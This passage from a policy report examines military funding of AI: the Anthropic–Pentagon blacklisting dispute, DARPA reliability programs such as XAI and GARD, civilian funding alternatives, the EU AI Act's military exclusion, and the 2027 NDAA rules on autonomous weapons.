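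On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On November 20, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) argued that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion under the 2018 law stands until a court decides otherwise.

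### Pressure beyond the contract

Anthropic's finance chief estimated that Pentagon work accounted for hundreds of millions of dollars of the company's expected 2026 revenue, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. But he thought the blacklisting could cost the company several billion dollars across the business, because other customers might leave too.

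Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) pointed out that Hegseth's announcement, taken literally, could also have cut Anthropic off from chips it needed to survive. Fortune (2026) reported that investors such as Amazon, Google and Nvidia might have had to sell their stakes. Both threats came from the government's power over other companies. Judge Lin similarly ruled that the government had acted as a sovereign and not just as a customer.

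Anthropic was in a good position to refuse. It had just raised $30 billion, and its revenue kept growing after the dispute began. But Lin had temporarily blocked the California measures in March, before their full effects could appear. Anthropic's growth therefore shows that it could survive losing the Pentagon as a customer, but not that it could have survived losing every company that works with the Pentagon.

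The Pentagon had alternatives too. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon at the height of the dispute. By September the military was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Replacing Claude took months, but it was possible because several developers could afford to train competing models.

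### Would a small customer become decisive in a slump?

Security customers would become more important to general model developers in a slump, though they would still provide only a minority of revenue. Suppose a developer earns $30 billion a year, including $500 million, or 1.7 percent, from security work. If the rest of its revenue fell by half, the security share would rise to 3.3 percent. Even if the rest fell by 90 percent, the security share would be less than 15 percent.

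A small customer can still matter a lot to a company that is running out of cash. Another $200 million might keep the company running long enough to find new investors, and a government contract might reassure them. A ban like the one Hegseth announced would also be a greater threat, because the company could not count on growth elsewhere to replace lost customers. Google and Microsoft would be harder to pressure than OpenAI or Anthropic because they have large businesses outside AI.

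The number of surviving developers could matter as much as their need for money. If several survived with idle computers and few customers, the Pentagon could make them compete to offer it better terms. If only one could still train a leading model, that company would be in a stronger position than Anthropic was in 2026, because the Pentagon could not easily replace it. The government might then use the Defense Production Act or offer a rescue with conditions.

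Struggling developers would probably loosen their restrictions on use before they changed their research. Dropping a contractual restriction takes no new engineering, so a fairly small payment could be enough if the company's leaders no longer felt able to refuse. Redirecting a laboratory toward surveillance or weapons would cost much more and could make its models less useful to the commercial customers it hoped to win back.

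Companies that specialize in military drones or targeting software have less bargaining power because they already depend on security agencies during a boom. In a crash, they would lose some of their private investors and depend even more on government orders.

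## Can security funding be steered toward reliability and civilian use?

Governments can steer some security funding toward reliability and civilian use, but they have had more success adding research programs than changing what armed forces buy. DARPA has paid for work on making AI easier to understand and harder to fool, and some of the resulting software is free to use. The main American program for dual-use technology lasted only a few years. European law exempts military AI, and Congress had not enacted its proposed 2027 rules for autonomous weapons by early December 2026.

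### Explainable AI

A neural network can be accurate without giving its users any idea how it reached an answer. According to Gunning, Vorm and colleagues in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, DARPA planned a program on this problem in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017), Gunning, the program's manager, listed questions a user might ask such a system, including "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?"

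The test problems came from surveillance and autonomy. In one, software had to pick out events of interest in mixed images, video and other data, and help an analyst judge its choices. In the other, it had to explain the decisions of an autonomous vehicle on a simulated mission. Even research on reliability can therefore advance the capabilities that security agencies favor. But DARPA also wanted a software library that others could adapt for defense or commercial use, according to the call for proposals quoted in *DARPA accepting proposals for explainable AI*.

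Eleven teams built systems and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. One of them, at Oregon State University, received $6.5 million over four years. If the others received about as much, the program cost nearly $80 million.

A team at the University of California, Los Angeles taught a robot to open medicine bottles with safety caps, then showed people different explanations of its actions. People trusted the robot more when they could watch its decisions unfold than when they read a summary. But the explanations that increased trust the most did not come from the parts of the system that contributed most to its success. A convincing explanation could therefore lead people to trust a machine more than they should, which would be dangerous in a weapon.

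Companies adopted tools for explaining AI, but most came from outside the program. Two of the most popular are LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017), both from the University of Washington. They estimate how much each input, such as a borrower's income, contributed to a prediction. LIME received some military research funding, while SHAP's sponsors were civilian, including the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health. Amazon and IBM have included SHAP in their tools for checking models. DARPA probably did more to establish explanation as a research subject than to supply the methods companies use.

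### Deceptive inputs and assured autonomy

An attacker can fool image recognition software with changes that a person would ignore. In a 2017 experiment, researchers put stickers on a stop sign and the software read it as a speed limit sign. In 2019, DARPA announced a program to defend against such attacks, called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). It chose Intel and Georgia Tech to lead one of the program's teams in 2020.

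Earlier defenses often failed because their inventors had tested them against weak attacks. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defenses that a leading conference had just accepted, and defeated six completely and a seventh in part. GARD therefore paid for a shared testing system, Armory, in which researchers could try many attacks on the same defense. It also paid IBM to extend a toolbox of attacks and defenses that the company had released in 2018. Both are free, so a bank or carmaker can use them too.

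GARD did not produce the guaranteed robustness its name refers to. In 2024 a model from researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory set a record on a standard test by correctly classifying about 74 percent of small images that an attacker had slightly altered. People classify about 90 percent correctly. DARPA passed GARD's tools to the Pentagon's AI office that same year.

Another program, Assured Autonomy, began with a 2017 call for proposals and looked for ways to show that a machine that learns will behave safely. It supported work on an experimental Boeing system that used a neural network to keep a taxiing aircraft on the center line of a runway. Researchers specified a range of weather, lighting and starting positions for a flight simulator. Software searched those conditions for failures and found some in which the aircraft left the runway. The researchers worked out the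 causes, retrained the network on similar cases and removed several of the failures. The method suits civilian aircraft just as well, but it can find only the failures that the simulator can reproduce.

In 2018 DARPA promised to spend more than $2 billion over several years on AI Next, a campaign that included work on reliability. The total also covered many other subjects, so it is only an upper limit on what the agency planned to spend on making AI reliable.

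### What a military buyer needs

Gunning told AFCEA, a military communications association, that black-box software may be good enough for many commercial uses, but that some government, military and medical users need to know how it reached a decision. Much of this difference comes from how much harm an error can do. Accuracy of 99 percent would be fine for sorting holiday photographs. But if a program examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military, and classifies 99 percent of each kind correctly, it will flag 99 military vehicles and 99 civilian ones, so half its alerts will be wrong.

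A military system also faces an enemy who looks for its mistakes and repeats whatever causes them. Ordinary tests measure how often software fails by chance, but it can fail far more often when someone is trying to make it fail. Banks and email providers face similar attackers, so they are the civilian customers most likely to benefit from military research on deception, just as hospitals are most likely to benefit from research on explanation.

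Armed forces don't always put reliability first. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy memo stating that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, contrast the memo with a law passed a month earlier that requires the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of delay against the security benefits of protecting its AI. Existing policy on autonomous weapons also lets the deputy secretary waive the usual reviews for an "urgent military need".

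Secrecy makes flaws harder to find and fix. Outside researchers can't test a classified system, and a developer may never learn how its product failed in the field. The 2026 law requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have fewer users than that.

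Urgency can also improve reliability if soldiers report failures and engineers respond quickly, as Ukrainian drone makers have done when Russian jamming changed. This feedback works best for cheap machines in constant use, and would be a poor way to learn about rare errors in software that selects targets.

### The Technology Reinvestment Project

The Clinton administration made the most direct American attempt to turn defense research money toward civilian use. Its Technology Reinvestment Project began in 1993, when defense contractors were losing business after the Cold War. DARPA (then called ARPA) ran it with NSF, NASA and the Commerce, Energy and Transportation departments. Groups of companies, universities and laboratories proposed technologies with both military and commercial uses, and had to pay at least half the cost of development projects.

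The project's first competition drew about 2,850 proposals asking for $8.5 billion, 18 times the $472 million available. Its main subjects included electronics, vehicles, shipbuilding and health care, but not AI. The project helped start CommerceNet, a California consortium that promoted business on the internet in 1994, when few companies had tried it.

The project was supposed to help defense companies find new markets, make American industry more competitive and give the military cheaper technology. Those aims attracted many applicants, but they also gave opponents several reasons to attack it. Republicans won control of Congress in November 1994, and many of them saw the project as industrial policy, in which the government chooses which companies and products to support. Others objected to spending the defense budget on civilian industry while the armed forces were short of money for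 training and equipment.

The administration tried to save the project by tying it more closely to military needs. A 1996 General Accounting Office report, subtitled *Recent Changes Place More Emphasis on Military Needs*, described the change. Congress, which had already taken back some of the money in 1995, then ended the project anyway. A smaller successor required an armed service to share the cost of each project, which gave each one a military customer but left less room for technology that mainly helped civilians.

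A change in political control ended the project before anyone could judge most of its long-term results. It still showed that companies will compete for dual-use money when defense orders fall. We know less about whether they changed their research to get the money or only relabeled existing work.

Security funding can also produce civilian benefits that nobody planned or predicted. The National Research Council notes that Lisp, developed at MIT with military support, needed automatic memory management, and that its work on this problem strongly influenced later languages such as Java.

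### Could civilian agencies be the steady buyer?

Civilian agencies pay for about as much AI research as the Pentagon does, excluding weapons, equipment and classified work. According to Stanford's AI Index, they budgeted about $1.7 billion for it in fiscal 2022. The Pentagon requested $1.1 billion for unclassified AI research the following year, and $2.2 billion for fiscal 2027. These figures come from different years and may not use the same definition of AI. NSF alone reports spending more than $700 million a year on AI.

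Rescuing 1,000 dismissed researchers, which the previous section estimated would cost $500 million a year, would raise that civilian total by about 29 percent. Congress has approved larger increases. In the 2009 recession it gave NSF an extra $3 billion, roughly half the agency's usual annual budget. NSF could spend the money quickly because it already had more good proposals than it could fund. Congress might not do the same in an AI crash without a recession.

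Civilian money has supported an unpopular line of AI research before. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a nonprofit that receives government money, began a small program on neural networks under Geoffrey Hinton, when most of the field had lost interest in them. The program brought together several people who later made deep learning successful. It cost little because it paid for ideas and meetings and did not need enormous computers.

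Large models are harder to support this way. In 2023 a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a national computing service for AI researchers. That six-year total is less than 6 percent of what the Pentagon requested for AI computing infrastructure in fiscal 2027 alone. After a crash, though, civilian agencies could rent idle computers at the same low prices as the military.

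Politics is the bigger obstacle. For fiscal 2026, the Trump administration proposed cutting NSF's budget by 57 percent, although it wanted to protect AI. Congress rejected most of the cut. Pellens and colleagues found that public research money for universities tends to rise and fall with the economy. Congress would therefore have to plan for countercyclical civilian funding, for example by letting NSF fund a reserve list of good AI proposals whenever private investment fell by a set amount.

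Civilian agencies would also need to buy products, because research grants don't create a market. The Postal Service supported research on software for reading ZIP codes and also had a use for it. Today, a health service that bought software for reading scans could similarly give developers a reason to work on accuracy, and on medical images instead of military ones.

### The European exclusion

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems that could endanger people's health, safety or rights. Developers of these "high-risk" systems must manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight and meet standards of accuracy and robustness. But Article 2 excludes any system sold or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private company.

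The EU's AI Act excludes military, defense and national security uses, because EU treaties leave national security to the member states and, according to the Act's preamble, international law is the better framework for the use of lethal force. The Act does apply to ordinary police and border work. It treats many uses of AI in that work as high-risk and restricts police use of live face recognition in public places. The boundary may be hard to enforce, because a government can describe some surveillance as either law enforcement or national security.

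A company that adapts a military system for civilian customers must comply with the Act, and this requirement could discourage it from adapting the system. In the earlier worked example, adapting a finished security product for civilians brought an expected gain of 10 in a slump. If compliance cost more than that, the company would sell only to the military.

A company that expects most of its sales to be civilian has to meet the Act's standards anyway, so it would probably sell much the same product to a defense ministry. The exclusion should therefore have the most effect on specialist military suppliers and on start-ups that can't afford to prepare for both markets.

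The European Defence Fund, which has about €8 billion for 2021 to 2027, cannot fund lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over strikes on people. EU member states can still fund such weapons themselves.

### The 2027 American defense bills

The National Defense Authorization Act, passed every year, sets American military policy. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes rules the Senate Armed Services Committee added to its version of the act in June. Pentagon policy already calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but doesn't clearly define them. The committee's bill would require that operators be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, stop it and take manual control. The weapon would also have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, much as DARPA's explainability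 program intended.

The bill would prohibit AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon but allow it to help choose nuclear targets. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the bill would also ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. The Arms Control Association considers its protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in other Democratic proposals. The committee still urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of military AI.

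The House Armed Services Committee's lighter version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and set out how it identifies the people responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending an attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the committee's version would also require guidelines for software that recommends targets or helps plan operations. Rules for autonomous weapons can miss targeting software because much of it never fires anything. The bill the House passed would also create a system for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

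On June 5, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to revise its autonomous weapons policy within 90 days. Small Wars Journal notes that the human-judgment provision backed by Senator Mark Kelly would effectively override that order if it became law. The provision might still leave a gap, because Basumallik and colleagues found that the Senate version doesn't directly address the existing power to waive reviews.

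The House passed its bill in July. A Senate vote to begin debate failed 50 to 46 on July 14, short of the 60 votes needed, because Democrats objected to military action against Iran and to the size of the budget, not to anything concerning AI. Kelly himself had voted against the bill in committee, partly because of its $1.15 trillion cost. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) calculates that since 1977 these bills have become law an average of 45 days into the fiscal year, or mid-November. In early December, congressional leaders were still looking for a way to pass this one.

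### Would steering cost security or move the work elsewhere?

The best recent argument for steering is a DARPA contest that ended in August 2025. Teams built AI systems to find and repair security flaws in open-source software, including programs that hospitals and utilities depend on. In the final, the systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA gave the top three teams $8.5 million in prizes, and the finalists agreed to release their systems to the public. The military gained too because it uses much of the same software.

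Such contests don't stop anyone from buying weapons. Rules on weapons do have drawbacks, and requiring human control is the hardest case. An operator needs a radio link to take manual control of a drone, but enemies jam radio links, which is a major reason for making drones autonomous. A strict reading of the Senate rules could rule out the drones that work best under jamming. A looser reading might allow drones that turn back or shut down after losing contact, but those drones would fail to complete many missions.

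Openness also carries a risk, because anyone can download GARD's tools, including an opponent who wants to practice fooling American software. But many of the attacks were already public, and a defense that works only while it is secret is likely to fail once an enemy captures a drone that uses it. Publishing general methods while keeping a particular system's weaknesses secret would avoid most of the danger.

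The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* argued in October that the 2027 bill should require the Pentagon to protect safety, act ethically and meet its legal obligations. Opponents can reply that Russia and China won't follow such rules. That is a good reason not to give up a useful weapon, but it does little to justify buying an unreliable one, because a targeting system that confuses trucks with tanks wastes ammunition and may kill the wrong people whatever the enemy does.

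Restrictions can also move the work elsewhere without stopping it. Parts of Total Information Awareness continued on secret budgets after Congress ended the program, and scientists learned to reword their proposals after the Mansfield Amendment. When Google left Project Maven, other companies took over. In each case the restriction applied to one program, one source of funds or one supplier, but the demand for the work remained.

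A requirement that applies to everything the military buys would be harder to avoid, because it would still apply after a change of supplier or office. It would also give every supplier a reason to invest in testing and record-keeping, some of which could improve civilian products. Open-topic contracts could help by bringing in companies that already make reliable civilian software. But someone has to check that products meet the requirement, and the Senate bill gives much of that job to the Pentagon's operational test office, which lost about half its staff in 2025. The administration's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds.
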